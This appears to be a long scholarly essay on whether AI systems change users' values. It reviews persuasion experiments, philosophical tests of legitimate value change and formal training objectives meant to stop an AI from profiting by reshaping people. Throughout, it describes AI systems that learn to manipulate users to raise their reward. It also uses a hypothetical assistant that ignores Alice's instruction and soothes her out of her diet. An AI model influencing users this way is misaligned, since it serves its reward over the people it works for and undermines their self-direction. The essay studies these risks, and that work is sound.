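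Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents had basic facts about the participant, such as age and education. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding cases in which the two did equally well. This corresponds to odds about 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than people. The researchers measured agreement immediately after the debate, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's new opinion lasted.

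The longest-lasting effect is on beliefs. Costello and colleagues (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a version of GPT-4 instructed to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who stops believing that the government staged an attack has changed a factual belief, but may distrust the government as much as before. The researchers also chose the direction of the change, and most people would consider it an improvement.

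In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. Their four preregistered experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experts included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. They could choose their issues and do research in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even after the experts had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said at key moments.

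The researchers attribute most of this advantage to the AI's ability to supply a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If the researchers are right, that is a reason not to treat persuasion as value change, because information mainly changes what people believe, and their opinions may follow while their values stay the same. But the AI in these experiments was trying to persuade. A chatbot that became influential as a by-product of training might use flattery or repetition instead, and its effects might be different.

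### Moral judgments and value priorities

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring changes in values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, most in their early twenties, to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

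The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 about two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but only 26 people had given ratings low enough for this comparison. Teng and colleagues say the effects strengthened over the two weeks, though the final ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

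People who give an unusually high or low answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. This chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so the design makes it hard to separate its influence from that tendency. The comparison with the neutral chatbot may not reveal the tendency, because the ratings people discussed with it started near the middle on average, and rises and falls could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the tendency as an explanation.

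It is also doubtful that the chatbot changed the "moral values" in the title. Someone who cared less about favouritism in general would presumably want milder punishment for it, but when the chatbot argued for leniency, people's views on punishment did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because they instructed the chatbot to target only the ratings of immorality. Their explanation is plausible, and it fits a change of mind about particular cases better than a change in values.

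Rahman and colleagues used a 57-item questionnaire to measure directly how much people cared about each of 19 values, such as security and achievement, relative to the others. The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges the values in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Half of the circle covers a person's own interests, and the other half covers their relations with other people.

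Two hundred American adults each gave advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a version of the questionnaire after each one. Some discussed the second dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed text that the same models had helped to write. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and did not mention any values.

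People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to their own interests than the control group did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), and it came mainly from values such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. People's values did not become detectably more alike, and how they felt about the chatbot did not predict how much their values changed.

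Rahman and colleagues distinguish between the values active during a particular judgment and a person's underlying priorities, which usually change over years. They think the chatbots changed the active values but not the underlying priorities. However, the study had only about 50 people per group, so it could easily have missed a small lasting change. The control group also read AI-written text, so the comparison measures the effect of the conversation but not any effect of the text alone. The experiment does not show why the shift was towards self-interest. Training chatbots on users' approval might have caused it, but the researchers did not vary the training.

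Values can change for longer than this after a short intervention. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's value priorities, for instance by asking them to think about reasons for a particular value. The effects were small to medium, and those of one 30-minute session were still detectable four weeks later. So a questionnaire can detect lasting change, and a chatbot that tried to influence the same person every day would have far more opportunity to cause it.

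### The experiment that is missing

No study seems to have measured a lasting change in people's values caused by an AI that was optimising for their satisfaction or for accuracy. The AI systems that learned to change their users did so in training with simulated users. The persuasion experiments involved real people, but the chatbots had been told to persuade them. The WildChat analysis by Qiu and colleagues followed real users for a year, but it tracked which subjects they discussed, not their values.

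A randomised trial could measure it. Volunteers would use an assistant for six months to plan their leisure, money and charitable giving, and the researchers would assign each of them to one of four groups:

| Group | What the volunteers use | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | An assistant that the researchers keep retraining to maximise its users' total satisfaction over the six months | Can gain by changing people |
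| Swapped | The same, but users move between separately trained copies, so no copy gains much from its own influence | Can change people but has little reason to |
| Frozen | The original assistant, with no retraining | Shows the effect of using any assistant |
| None | Ordinary websites and apps | Stands in for the inaction baseline |

The researchers would measure values several times beforehand, because people's answers vary from one session to the next. They would also include choices with real consequences, such as how to divide a donation between charities. They would use early data to work out which values go with high ratings, and publish a prediction that the adaptive group would move towards those values. They would take the final measurements six months after everyone had stopped using the assistants.

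A difference between the frozen group and the group with no assistant would be a side effect of using one. If the adaptive and swapped groups differed in the predicted direction, that would be evidence that the assistant had changed people because doing so increased its reward. If swapping worked as badly as it did on the simulated news site, both groups would change and the comparison would understate the effect. To test accuracy instead of satisfaction, the researchers could reward the adaptive assistant for predicting its users' choices and check whether users shift towards values that make people easier to predict.

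The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. The smallest shift that Rahman and colleagues found right after a conversation, 0.37, would need about 115 people per group. A lasting shift of 0.1 would need about 1,570 per group, or more than 6,000 people before allowing for those who drop out. Measuring values repeatedly before the trial would reduce these numbers. The researchers would also need several separately trained assistants in each group that involves retraining, because otherwise they could not tell whether a result came from the objective or from a quirk of one training run.

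The researchers would have to tell volunteers that the assistant might influence them, though they could withhold the direction, and they would need to exclude dangerous topics such as drugs and self-harm. They might not need a company's largest model, since the model that learned to target 2% of its simulated users had only eight billion parameters. But that model trained on tens of thousands of simulated conversations, and a university would have to collect ratings on that scale from real people.

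## What makes a change of values legitimate

Such a trial could show that an assistant had changed its users' values, but not whether the change was legitimate. If the volunteers came to care more about achievement and less about their neighbours, someone would still have to explain how the assistant's influence differed from a good teacher's.

An AI could do a lot of good by changing people's values, as teachers and therapists do, so forbidding all such change would not be enough. A tutoring program might make a teenager care about chemistry, and a therapy program might help a lonely person to value company again. An AI can also do harm by keeping people's values as they are, as with the dinner user who had begun to care about animals. Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* therefore argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor hinder legitimate value change.

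A change is legitimate if the person has no good complaint against it, and philosophers disagree about which complaints are good. Four cases bring out the differences:

- A music teacher spends a year with a pupil who finds jazz boring, and the pupil comes to love it.
- An advertiser makes a man crave a fizzy drink he had never thought about, by showing it to him several times a day in the hands of laughing friends.
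- Alice's health assistant soothes her out of the diet she had asked it to enforce.
- A chatbot gives a man evidence that the government did not stage a terrorist attack. He drops the theory, and then stops caring about the movement that had grown up around it, so his values change along with his belief.

### How the change comes about

Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. A fairly elected government can be legitimate even if it governs badly. Similarly, she asks how a change of values came about rather than whether the new values are good, because the change also alters the standards by which the person would judge it.

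In Ammann's examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and ends up loving it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Most people would say that only Elsa has been wronged. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directs the process and could slow, stop or redirect it, whereas the cult's methods destroy Elsa's ability to control hers in this way, even if she went to the first meetings freely.

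Control comes in degrees. Ammann's third character, Finley, has no particular interest in jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Commercial motives influence which videos Finley sees, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, but nobody coerces Finley as the cult coerces Elsa. Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

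The music pupil's situation is like Daniel's, since he can ask for different pieces or give up the lessons. The man with the craving is more like Finley. He can look away from any one advert, but he is unlikely to notice the effect of hundreds of them. The believer in the conspiracy theory can argue back or close the window, but only if he knows what the chatbot is trying to do. Alice tried to direct her own change by telling the assistant to refuse her later requests, but it ignored that instruction, the only one that would have kept her on course.

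The philosopher Agnes Callard asks instead whether people bring about the change themselves. Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) distinguishes being changed from two ways of changing oneself. In self-cultivation, people change in order to serve something they already value. Callard gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing the meat they had cooked conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. In aspiration, people work towards a value that they do not yet have. For example, Bill has never liked classical music, but he takes a class, listens to a piece every night and buys a season ticket to the symphony. He has only an inkling of what is good about the music. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls a reason like his proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value the person cannot yet fully appreciate.

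Callard follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in distinguishing changing oneself from being changed. A change is the person's own work if they make it because they see a reason to be in the new condition. She also adopts Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves believing that it is good, having feelings about it, treating it as a reason to act, and thinking that all of these are warranted.

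The pupil passes Callard's test if he has an inkling and does the work. His teacher may help a great deal, but Callard compares such help to holding up a child who is learning to ride a bicycle, and easing off as the child finds their balance. The craving fails the test because repetition produced it, not a reason that the man saw. If he thinks the craving silly, it also lacks the fourth part of Scheffler's list and may not be a value at all. Alice's request was an act of self-cultivation. Callard accepts that an earlier self can have authority in such cases, as when somebody decides after careful thought to stop smoking. The resolution binds them later because temptation will distort their judgment, and Alice's assistant encouraged the temptation.

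The believer in the conspiracy theory is neither cultivating himself nor aspiring, because he never set out to change. But if he changed his mind because of the evidence, the change is his own by Raz's standard. A change can therefore be legitimate even if the person did not seek it.

Callard's account has a gap that matters for AI. She assumes that the changes she discusses are improvements, so her account can't distinguish Bill from somebody who works just as hard, with an inkling and a mentor, at becoming a fanatic. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book on aspiration, grants that she has noticed something real but objects that her aspirants don't desire what they pursue and only respect it intellectually. A pupil who simply enjoyed his first jazz concert and wanted more would fit her theory poorly, though few people would doubt that his change was legitimate.

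Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with people who come to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing, unlike those of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. One sign that a preference is adaptive is that it reverses when the options return, whereas preferences learned from experience tend to last.

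Elster's account gives no grounds for objecting to the teacher, who adds an option and takes none away, or to the chatbot, which supplies information. It also gives no grounds for objecting to the advertiser, because the man comes to want something new instead of giving up something out of reach. Alice's new contentment is sour grapes if she stops caring about her health because a healthy diet has come to seem hopeless without the assistant's help.

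Elster's account is most useful in cases that look harmless to the people in them. A dinner user who has seen only burgers for a year may feel entirely in control, because they order whatever they like every evening, and Ammann's test might not detect a problem. Elster would ask whether they would still like burgers best if soup and curry were offered again. The same question applies to the children of the lake town, who never had a music school.

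### Whose values should judge it

L. A. Paul doubts that people can always judge a change before making it. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), Paul imagines somebody with a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and say they would never go back, but the friends can't explain what it is like to anyone still human. The person can't compare the two lives, because only vampires know what it is like to be one. The friends' enthusiasm is poor evidence too, since they now have vampires' preferences.

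Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformation. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time teaches something that no description could, but leaves the person much as they were. Other experiences change what a person cares about. The hard choices involve both, such as whether a man who was born deaf should have a cochlear implant, or whether to have a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes having a first child as Paul's paradigm case. She recommends that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

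Many philosophers have replied to her, and Villiger (2024) surveys the debate. The reply most relevant to AI is Cath's *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, which argues that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. If so, people may know enough to choose sensibly without knowing everything, and an AI could help by telling them more.

The music pupil cannot know beforehand what it is like to love jazz, but he can choose to find out, a choice the man with the craving never had. Alice is much better placed than the would-be vampire, because she had lived with her usual eating habits for years and was not guessing when she asked for help changing them. The believer can check the evidence about the attack without first becoming a sceptic, so Paul's problem arises only for what the believer's life will be like without the movement.

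L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience counts against two simple rules that an engineer might give an AI assistant. If the assistant never encouraged a change that its user could not assess in advance, it could never encourage anyone to have a child. If it relied on how happy previous users were after changing, it would overlook that the change may have altered the values they use to judge it, as in Paul's example of people who become vampires and are then glad they did.

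Pettigrew's weighing of a person's different selves is meant for choices like these. He came to it while deciding whether to adopt a child, which might change how much he valued being childless. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that someone in this position should treat themselves as a collective whose members have different values. Each self rates the options, and the person chooses the option $a$ with the highest weighted total:

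$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(a)$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the rating that self $i$ gives option $a$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice's original self rates life on the diet at 9 and being soothed at 2. If the assistant enforces the diet, her later self complains but rates the result at 6. If it soothes her, her later self rates the result at 9. If the original self has weight $w$ and the later self $1 - w$, enforcing the diet scores $6 + 3w$ and soothing her scores $9 - 7w$. The assistant should therefore keep its word if $w$ is more than 0.3. With equal weights, the scores are 7.5 and 5.5.

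The verdict changes if the assistant is better at soothing. If it could make her later self rate the result at 20, soothing would score $20 - 18w$, and her original self would prevail only with a weight of more than two thirds. Pettigrew designed his method for people making their own choices, and it is much less safe when used by an AI that can influence the ratings. The craving exposes the same weakness, since the weighted total may favour the advertiser if the man enjoys every can and would otherwise have drunk water without complaint. The total probably favours the teacher as well, because the pupil gains a lasting pleasure in return for some boring evenings. It probably also favours the chatbot, because even the believer presumably wanted to know what had really happened.

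| | Music teacher | Advertiser | Alice's assistant | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammann: can the person direct and correct the change? | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes, if he knows its aim |
| Callard: is the change the person's own work? | Yes, if he works at it | No | No, it undid her own work | Yes, if the evidence moved him |
| Elster: did the person just adjust to fewer options? | No | No | Possibly | No |
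| Paul: could the person judge beforehand, or choose to find out? | Chose to find out | Neither | Could judge, and said no | Could judge the evidence |
| Pettigrew: does the weighted total favour the change? | Probably | Possibly | Depends on the weights | Probably |

The teacher's influence is legitimate on every account, and that of Alice's assistant is not clearly legitimate on any. The accounts disagree about the advertiser. Elster's question does not apply to him and Pettigrew's might vindicate him, while the others object that the man he influenced neither chose the change nor saw a reason for it. That objection seems right, and it would hold even if the drink were not bad for the man.

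### Approval that the change itself produces

The most natural test is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad of the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use something like it for nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that make people more likely to choose one option, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria. They think nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) acknowledges that this is ambiguous, because people may judge differently before and after the nudge. He separates cases in which people had a clear preference beforehand, cases in which they lack self-control, and cases in which the nudge creates the preference. Alice's case belongs with the first two, so her original judgment should count, while the craving belongs with the third.

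In such cases, approval is weak evidence that the change was legitimate. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the objection that people may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that after a life-changing choice people might have been happy either way, so their approval cannot show which option was better. The residents of the lake town, for example, would be content as either anglers or musicians.

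The best reply is that a change rarely alters everything a person cares about. Alice may now care little about her health, but she presumably still cares about honesty and promise-keeping. She can judge the assistant by those values, since it agreed to refuse her and then didn't. If she still approves once she knows exactly how it won her over, her approval is some evidence that the change was legitimate.

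Callard considers a related exercise and finds it of little use. Somebody with three values can ask whether a person with only two of them ought to adopt the third, but since they already hold all three, the answer doesn't tell them what to do. This is a good objection to using the exercise to acquire values. It has less force here, because the aim is to judge what somebody else did. Setting aside the value that the other party produced is a sensible precaution, much as a court excludes a juror whom the defendant has paid.

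The reply does not work for changes that affect all of a person's values. A parent's new love for a child may reorder everything else the parent values, leaving no unchanged value from which to judge the change. A gradual influence could have the same result by altering a person's values one at a time, with each change acceptable by the standards of the others. In those cases somebody has to examine the record of how the change happened, because nobody who has been through it can judge it impartially.

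### Approval that has to come first

Asking people beforehand whether they endorse a change would protect both Alice and Bob, who did not want to be shown conspiracy theories. But it would also stop people from growing. Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that people can endorse only what they already value, so prior endorsement can never produce a new value. She adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If someone's new values follow from the old ones, they are not really new. If they do not follow, they seem to have arrived by accident or from outside, and the person did not create them.

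She lets the later self set the standard. Aspirants look up to the person they hope to become and measure their present efforts against that person, as Bill does when he pinches himself to stay awake in a concert. This is uncomfortable for anyone worried about AI, because Alice's assistant also served her later self. But Bill is working towards his later self, while Alice had asked for help in becoming someone other than the person she became.

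Economists have another reason to doubt that prior approval can settle whether a change of values is legitimate. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to using people's own error-corrected preferences as the standard, because behavioural economics finds that people do not have a stable ranking of their options in the first place.

Advance approval can still work if people approve the process instead of the result. Bill doesn't know what he will come to love, but he can agree to a subject, a teacher and a length of time, and keep the right to stop. Callard's discussion of universities suggests that an assistant with this permission should neither choose Bill's tastes for him nor just keep playing him the pop he already likes. She rejects the parental attitude, in which the teacher decides what would be a good life for the student, as disrespectful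 to adults. She also rejects treating students as customers who already know what they want, since they come to university partly to learn what to want. She remembers a teacher who listened to her answer, said only "Another sentence", and never suggested that she become anything in particular.

Inklings are easy to find, so an assistant trying to steer its user towards jazz could treat one stray remark about a saxophone as an invitation. Callard makes a similar complaint about Paul's suggestion that a general wish for new preferences can be a reason for life-changing choices. That wish would be as good a reason for emigrating as for having a child. The assistant would need specific permission, and would have to ask for it again as the person changed.

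Asking again is difficult in Alice's case because she asked for a process that she could not stop. When she later wants a burger, she is, in a sense, also trying to correct the course of a change, but an assistant that always let her would be useless to her. Ammann admits that people may sometimes do better by committing themselves to a change for a while. According to *The citizen choice architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020), however, many countries do not let people make binding agreements with their future selves, such as banning themselves from casinos. A reasonable compromise would let Alice cancel the diet after a delay of a few days, which would give a craving time to pass but still let her act on a considered change of mind. The assistant would also have to refrain from trying to influence her during the delay.

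### An open persuader that nobody can resist

Suppose an AI tells its user that it wants them to care less about career and more about family. It answers questions honestly, shows its sources and lets the user leave at any time. It seems to pass Ammann's test. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-argued champion debaters, and a stronger system might persuade nearly everyone of whatever it wanted. Its users would then be able to correct the process but would almost never do so.

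The best reply is to measure whether people can correct a change, instead of inferring it from the terms of service. If people with very different starting values and objections all end up where the AI was aiming, then nothing they did made any difference, and they were not directing the process. Researchers could also give the same AI the opposite aim with a comparable group of people. If it succeeds equally often both ways, its skill decided the outcome, rather than the merits of the case. In the small study by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot moved moral ratings in both directions. Costello and colleagues tested only one direction, so their result does not show how well their chatbot would have argued for conspiracy theories.

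The comparison is easiest to interpret when the dispute is about facts, since evidence ought to make the true side easier to defend. It is less conclusive for values, because a gifted teacher might be able to bring the same pupil to love either jazz or folk music without wronging him. But an AI can reach more people than a teacher can, just as Gail's recommender could reach more people than a friend who likes archery. So a test of a single conversation probably has to come with limits on how many people one persuader can reach, and with some assurance that those people also hear from others who want something different.

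Callard's image of the bicycle suggests also checking whether a new value lasts after the influence ends, which takes time but no comparison group. If the pupil still loves jazz a year after his last lesson, and by then disagrees with his teacher about which records are good, the taste has become his own. If a user's new devotion to family fades within weeks of losing the assistant, it depended on the assistant.

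Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point, to be tested against harder cases such as parenting and education. She accepts that insisting on it can mean losing something good, because she thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse. Under her test, for example, nobody should press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, unless it somehow gave everyone affected a way to back out.

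## Formal rules for which influence an AI may exert

To train an AI to exert only legitimate influence, engineers need a formula for "legitimate". Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates in their model of a person whose ratings change. Three of them, including real-time reward, use the person's changing ratings to evaluate the AI, which is how Bob ends up with his conspiracy theories. The other five either use a fixed standpoint or restrict what the AI may do to the person. In the formulas below, $r_\theta(t)$ is the rating that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to step $t$, and the AI acts for $H$ steps.

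### The values the person started with

One rule judges every step by the person's state at the outset, $\theta_0$:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_0}(t)$$

This rule is appealing because the AI can't improve its ratings by changing the person who gives them. If it made Bob a believer, the original Bob's ratings would still count against it, so it doesn't convert him. The rule permits any influence that the person's original self would welcome, including influence that stops them from changing.

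Suppose Bob already believes the theories when the AI arrives. The AI then keeps showing them to him and, if he somehow recovers, converts him back. This is lock-in in the strict sense. Retraining the AI on his current values doesn't help, because the AI has kept him a believer and he will ask to stay one. The cooking game has a milder version of lock-in. A player who at first cares only about plates will begin to like onions after carrying one, and may then spend less time on plates. The robot therefore has a reason to stop the player from picking up a first onion, even when carrying it would raise the score.

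Serving someone's initial values can lead them away from those values. In the case adapted from Parfit, the poet's life is best by Derek's initial ratings, so the AI motivates him to take it up. He comes to hate it and, in the paper's numbers, rates each further step at −10. The AI goes on encouraging him because only his initial ratings enter the formula, and it would do the same if he rated each step at −1,000. Some readers will think that the achievement was worth his misery. Carroll and colleagues count the case as a failure but accept that such verdicts are open to dispute.

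In a smaller example of the same thing, a man called Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. The original Charlie rates two units at 0 and one unit at −1. The anxious Charlie rates two units at −5, because he is worried and still short of his target.

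The outcome is no better for the news reader. With the earlier numbers, ten days of clickbait total 80 by a trusting reader's ratings, and ten days of news total 60. But the reader stops trusting the feed after the first day, so the ratings they actually give the clickbait total 8 + 9 × 1 = 17.

### The values the person would have had without the AI

To avoid lock-in, the natural-shifts rule judges each step by the values the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing:

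$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the dinner user who has read about factory farming would care about animals by next year without the assistant. Next year's score then gives 70% of its weight to the ratings of a person who cares about animals, so an assistant that kept pushing burgers on the user would lower its score.

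This rule also fails in Derek's case. Without the AI, he would keep his ambition and still do nothing about it, so his natural values are the same as his initial ones and the AI pushes him into poetry as before. The reader would have gone on trusting the feed, so the AI shows clickbait, and it frightens Charlie for the same reason. The rule also stops the AI from trying to help people become better than they would have been without it. If someone was drifting into compulsive gambling, their assistant would judge its work by a compulsive gambler's values.

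### A ban on influence

A third rule keeps real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the course of the person's values exactly as it would have been:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_t}(t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An AI under this rule may do anything for people that doesn't affect what they come to want. It leaves Bob, Derek and Charlie alone and gives the reader ordinary news.

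However, the two sides have to be equal, so a policy that makes any later taste even slightly more likely breaks the rule. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction satisfies it. A tutor or a therapist would break the rule, and so would Alice's assistant if it kept its promise. Alice asked for help because she expected to stop caring about her health without it. Keeping her caring would change the course of her values, so the rule would forbid the help she asked for.

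### One privileged set of values

Designers who are confident about which values are right can judge everything by those, whatever the person happens to feel:

$$U_{\text{privileged}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta^*}(t)$$

The privileged state $\theta^*$ might be the person's judgment with its biases removed, or what they would want after ideal reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition. The rule permits any influence, however strong, that $\theta^*$ favours. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with such influence if $\theta^*$ is right.

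The formula doesn't help the designers choose which values to privilege. If they privilege Derek's ambition, the AI makes him a poet, and if they privilege the regrets of the poet he would become, it leaves him alone. The person may also not end up holding the values the AI serves, since judging by Derek's ambition destroys that ambition. An idealised self may be one that nobody could become, in which case the designers have to guess its ratings.

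### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids picking a judge. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. With $V_\theta(\pi)$ standing, as before, for the expected total of policy $\pi$ by the ratings of state $\theta$, the condition is

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

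The full rule, called ParetoUD, then picks a permitted policy that no other permitted policy beats. One policy beats another if every self rates it at least as highly and some self rates it higher. The idea resembles a participation constraint in game theory, which requires a deal to leave each party no worse off than walking away. It also generalises Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge should be one that people judge beneficial both before and after it.

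The rule never compares one self's ratings with another's, so an AI gains nothing by making someone rate more generously. It also allows some influence, as in the paper's example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is better, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may push Taylor either way.

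Cases like Taylor's are rare. The original Bob ranks inaction above any policy that shows him a conspiracy theory, so his veto leaves inaction as the only option. In general, a single self who ranks inaction first blocks every policy it ranks lower, and the more selves a person could become, the more likely one of them is to object. Inaction always passes, because the test is whether every self ranks a policy at least as high as inaction.

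Selves who would exist only if the AI misbehaved also have a veto. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to enforce her diet, but it could instead soothe her into giving it up. The soothed Alice, happy with her burgers, would rate an enforced diet below having no assistant at all. Her veto counts because Alice could become her, so the assistant may not enforce the diet, even though it could create this self only by disobeying Alice. A less manipulative assistant, unable to produce that self, would be allowed to enforce the diet.

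In Charlie's case the rule fails in the opposite way, by letting the AI frighten him. The original Charlie prefers two units of water to one, and so do the anxious Charlies who aim for three or four, since one unit would leave them even further short. No version of Charlie can object to becoming anxious, because the anxiety lowers that version's rating of both options equally. So the rule can permit a policy that makes the person feel worse at every step than they would have felt without the AI.

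| Rule | Bob, not yet a believer | Derek | News reader | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Frightens him |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait | Frightens him |
| Ban on influence | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves him alone |
| Veto for every self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | May frighten him |

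The veto also doesn't determine what to do when the selves agree that something should happen but disagree about what. If every possible resident of the lake town would prefer either a lake or a music school to an unspent budget, both plans pass. The veto then allows the AI to choose the lake because anglers are easier to please.

When inaction is the only policy left, Carroll and colleagues suggest that the developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

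### Taking away the reward for changing people

A different approach leaves the AI free to influence people but removes its incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts with the concept of delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be an example. There may be no defensible ranking of such beliefs, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one. They may also simply want the AI to ignore these beliefs, much as a judge applies the law as it stands whatever the political consequences.

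The AI's actions can raise its reward along several causal paths. Showing burgers can please a user who already likes them, and it can also make the user like burgers, which raises reward later. A path-specific objective counts only the first path.

1. The designers name the delicate part of the world, $Z$, and a default action, $\bar{a}$, such as a blank screen.
2. For each action $a$ that the AI might take, a causal model works out how $Z$ would have developed after the default action.
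3. The model then predicts the total reward for $a$, with $Z$ held to that course while everything else responds to $a$.
4. The AI takes the action with the highest prediction.

With $\pi$ standing for the policy that the AI expects to follow afterwards, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathcal{U}\left(a,\ \pi,\ Z_{\bar{a}}\right)$$

For the dinner assistant, $Z$ is the user's tastes. The calculation assumes that tonight's display cannot change them, so showing burgers brings no more reward than showing soup, and the assistant has no incentive to build a habit in the user. Learning that the user wants soup in cold weather still increases its reward. In effect, the designers train the AI on the fixed-values test that distinguished the guessing assistant from the delivery assistant.

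The delivery assistant passes that test, so it would still send burgers every night and the user's tastes would still shift. Each decision also starts from the user's current state, so earlier side effects become part of the default. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects can remain. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure on the right spots but withstands fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

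Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves while influences pull them in many directions. That is less reassuring if one system advises millions of people and pulls them all the same way. A single bad outcome from ordinary behaviour can show that something is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, and cite the simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues used. Farquhar and colleagues add that several earlier remedies, including some for learning a reward function online and for the hidden incentives that Krueger's team studied, also depend on an unstated assumption of stability.

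Derek's case is a problem for this method too. If his ambition counts as delicate, the calculation keeps it as it would have been without the AI's influence, and the ambitious Derek rates the poet's life highly. Carroll and colleagues therefore group the method with the natural-shifts rule.

The score is also hard to measure. Beyond effects one step ahead, it cannot be measured by experiment, because it describes a world in which the AI acted one way and people's values developed as though it had acted another, and no group of users can be observed under those conditions. A company would need a causal model that it trusted, and if that model were wrong about how tastes form, the company would misjudge what the AI may do.

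### What it means for an AI to do nothing

The natural-shifts rule, the ban and the veto all refer to inaction, and path-specific objectives need a default action. Inaction is easy to picture for Alice's assistant, since she could have declined to install it. It is harder to picture for a news feed, which has to put something at the top of the page. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers who study how far social media algorithms amplify content have used several baselines: the newest posts first, a different recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. A feed may look influential compared with one baseline and harmless compared with another. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

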